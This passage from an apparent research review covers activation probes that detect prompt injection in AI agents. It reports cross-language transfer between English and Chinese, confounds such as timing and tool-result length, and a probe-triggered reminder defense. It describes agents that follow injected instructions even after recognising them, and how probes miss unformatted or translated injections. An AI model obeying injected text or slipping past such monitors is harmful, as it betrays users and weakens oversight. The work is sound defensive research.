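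Exposure to an attack was easier to detect than compliance with it. Qwen3-8B probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891 across different held-out sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. Success also depends on the agent's later actions, which may not yet be determined when the probe reads its activations.

### The English–Chinese test

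For the language test, Dong and colleagues made a Chinese copy of the benchmark, translating the user's side and the content of the tools but keeping the structure of the tasks, tools and injections. They ran Qwen3-8B on the copy and trained probes on about 32,000 English examples, 28,000 Chinese ones, or both. Each test set had about 31,000 examples from the 16 unseen settings.

| Training language | Layer | AUROC, English | AUROC, Chinese |
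|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 34 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The single-language probes did about equally well when each was tested in its own language, so the losses of 0.035 and 0.023 in the other language come from the transfer between languages rather than from a harder Chinese test.

These gaps may matter more in practice than they seem to. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets a separate threshold in each language to keep false alarms at 1%, the English-trained probe would catch about 67% of injections in English and 45% in Chinese. Joint training removes almost all of the gap, although the joint probe also had about twice as much training data.

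The researchers tried all 36 layers and chose layer 25 because it had the highest average transfer score across English to Chinese and Chinese to English. They chose layer 34 for the joint probe by its average score in the two languages. They used the test data to make both choices. A developer with no labeled Chinese examples couldn't have chosen layers this way, and might have picked one where transfer was worse.

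Transfer was steadier from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. The Chinese-trained probe had the higher transfer score in 31 of the 36 layers, with the largest lead around layers 16 to 21. The English-trained probe's score peaked at layer 2 and was less stable in the middle layers.

Dong and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. An English-trained probe might rely on features specific to English, while Chinese examples might lead a probe to use features that both languages share. The agent also behaved differently in the two languages. Of 23,654 matched moments, 2,797 (about 12%) had an injection in the latest tool result in one language but not in the other, so the scores reflect differences in what the agent did as well as in its language.

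The early peak is odd if languages share meaning mainly in the middle layers. A probe at layer 2 may be detecting something simpler than meaning, such as the format or length of the conversation, which a faithful translation would mostly preserve.

### Whether the probe detects the injection

Kale and Vishwanath tested that suspicion in English on six open models, including Qwen3-8B. They trained a classifier on seven facts about each conversation, such as the number of steps so far and the length of the latest tool result, and no activations. On the usual kind of test, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 in applications that were not in its training data. The English-trained probe's 0.940 in Chinese falls in the same range.

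The negative examples come from other moments in the attacked conversations, so a detector can identify injections by their timing and the length of the tool result. Injections tend to appear at predictable steps, and they make the tool result longer. Testing on new applications doesn't remove these clues if they also appear there.

The team therefore compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment. They also trained new probes on some of these versions, but not on the harmless instructions to people. The table gives the median percentage flagged at the default threshold by probes trained with Dong and colleagues' recipe ("standard") and by probes trained on the new data ("matched").

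| | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless notice formatted like an injection | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Injection without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

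Part of the improvement in the first row comes from fitting the probe differently, but most of the improvement in the second row comes from the new examples. The fix worsens detection in new applications, where the matched probe misses many injections that have no special formatting.

The standard probes do partly detect the injection itself. Their median AUROC for ranking attacks above the same conversations without the injection was 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones, compared with only 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven conversation facts. Qwen3-8B's probe also reached 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks. So the Chinese result probably reflects both real transfer and shared clues, in unknown proportions. Repeating the comparison with injection-free versions of the Chinese conversations would separate the two.

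The format of the conversation also matters. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts into one fixed layout, the user's task followed by the outside content. An adapted version of the exposure probe had an AUROC of 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.855 for attacks that succeeded and 0.615 for attacks that failed, so a probe trained to detect exposure can still partly measure compliance.

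That could affect other languages, since Shi and colleagues found that translating injections often made them less successful. If a model only partly understands a Swahili injection and ignores it, the probe may give it a low score. Missing that injection does little immediate damage. But a later model with better Swahili might follow it, and a developer who tested the probe only on successful attacks wouldn't know how it scores failed ones.

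### Languages and mixtures still to test

Chinese is an easy test for Qwen, which probably saw a lot of Chinese text in training, so the result is weak evidence about Swahili or Amharic. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, English-trained probes for harmful requests did much worse on hard negatives in those two languages. A change of language might hurt an injection probe less than a harmful-request probe, because it can use an instruction's position and formatting without understanding the words. But a probe that relies on those clues also tends to flag harmless text.

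AUROC also doesn't show whether scores shift between English and Chinese. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the same problem for monitors that use activations to detect false answers. Correct and false answers can be almost perfectly separable in both English and Urdu, yet a threshold set on English can have almost zero accuracy in Urdu. Training on all five languages in the study brought performance close to that of detectors trained on the language being tested, much as joint training did for English and Chinese injections.

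The Chinese copy translates both the user's side and the tool content, so it doesn't test an English injection on a Chinese page. No one tested harmless embedded instructions in Chinese either, and these could be a particular problem for Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues compared the probe's scores with the model's own answers about the conversation. Of 128 candidate descriptions, the best match was that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. Ordinary pages contain many directives, and a probe that has learned to recognize them in English may score them differently in another language.

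The other multilingual work on detecting injections doesn't use activations. Muhtadi and Tazwar trained text classifiers in English and Bangla. *AgentShield* (2026) uses deception to detect agents that are already compromised, and tests this method with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and mixed languages. With GPT-4o-mini, the detection rate was 45.3% in English, 34.4% in Kurdish and 32.8% in mixed languages. With DeepSeek-V3, it was between 24.7% and 26.6% in all four language conditions. The paper says the largest gap between English and Kurdish was 6.4 points, apparently based on repeated trials on two applications, but the GPT-4o-mini rates above differ by 10.9 points.

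Researchers already have much of the material for a broader test of probes. The web pages that Chen and colleagues collected come with clean copies that differ only in the injection, and with labels for the language of the page and of the injection. Running an open model on these pairs would show whether a probe detects the injection, the change of language or neither. Someone would probably still have to write new examples for low-resource languages.

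### From detection to defense

A model can obey an injection even when its internal state carries a strong signal of the attack. Dong and colleagues examined 634 moments at which the probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 31% of them, the model never considered the risk in its written reasoning. In another 47%, it recognized the risk but didn't respond defensively. Only 22% contained both a defensive judgment and a safe action.

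The signal seems to form before chat training, since probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. This is mildly encouraging for other languages because pretraining covers far more of them than safety training does. However, the same conversational clues could have helped these probes too.

When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the defense starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the tool's text may contain an injected task and that the model should return to the user's request. The reminder stays active for the next three turns. In eight difficult settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly described the instructions it should ignore and then followed them.

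Dong and colleagues didn't test this defense in Chinese. If Chinese injections score lower than English ones, a defense with a cutoff of 0.5 could omit the reminder when an injection is present. A developer could lower the cutoff, since a false alarm adds a reminder and doesn't block anything. But unnecessary reminders also interfere with normal tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 54.3% of them with the reminder at every turn, compared with 69.1% when the probe's score determined whether to add it.
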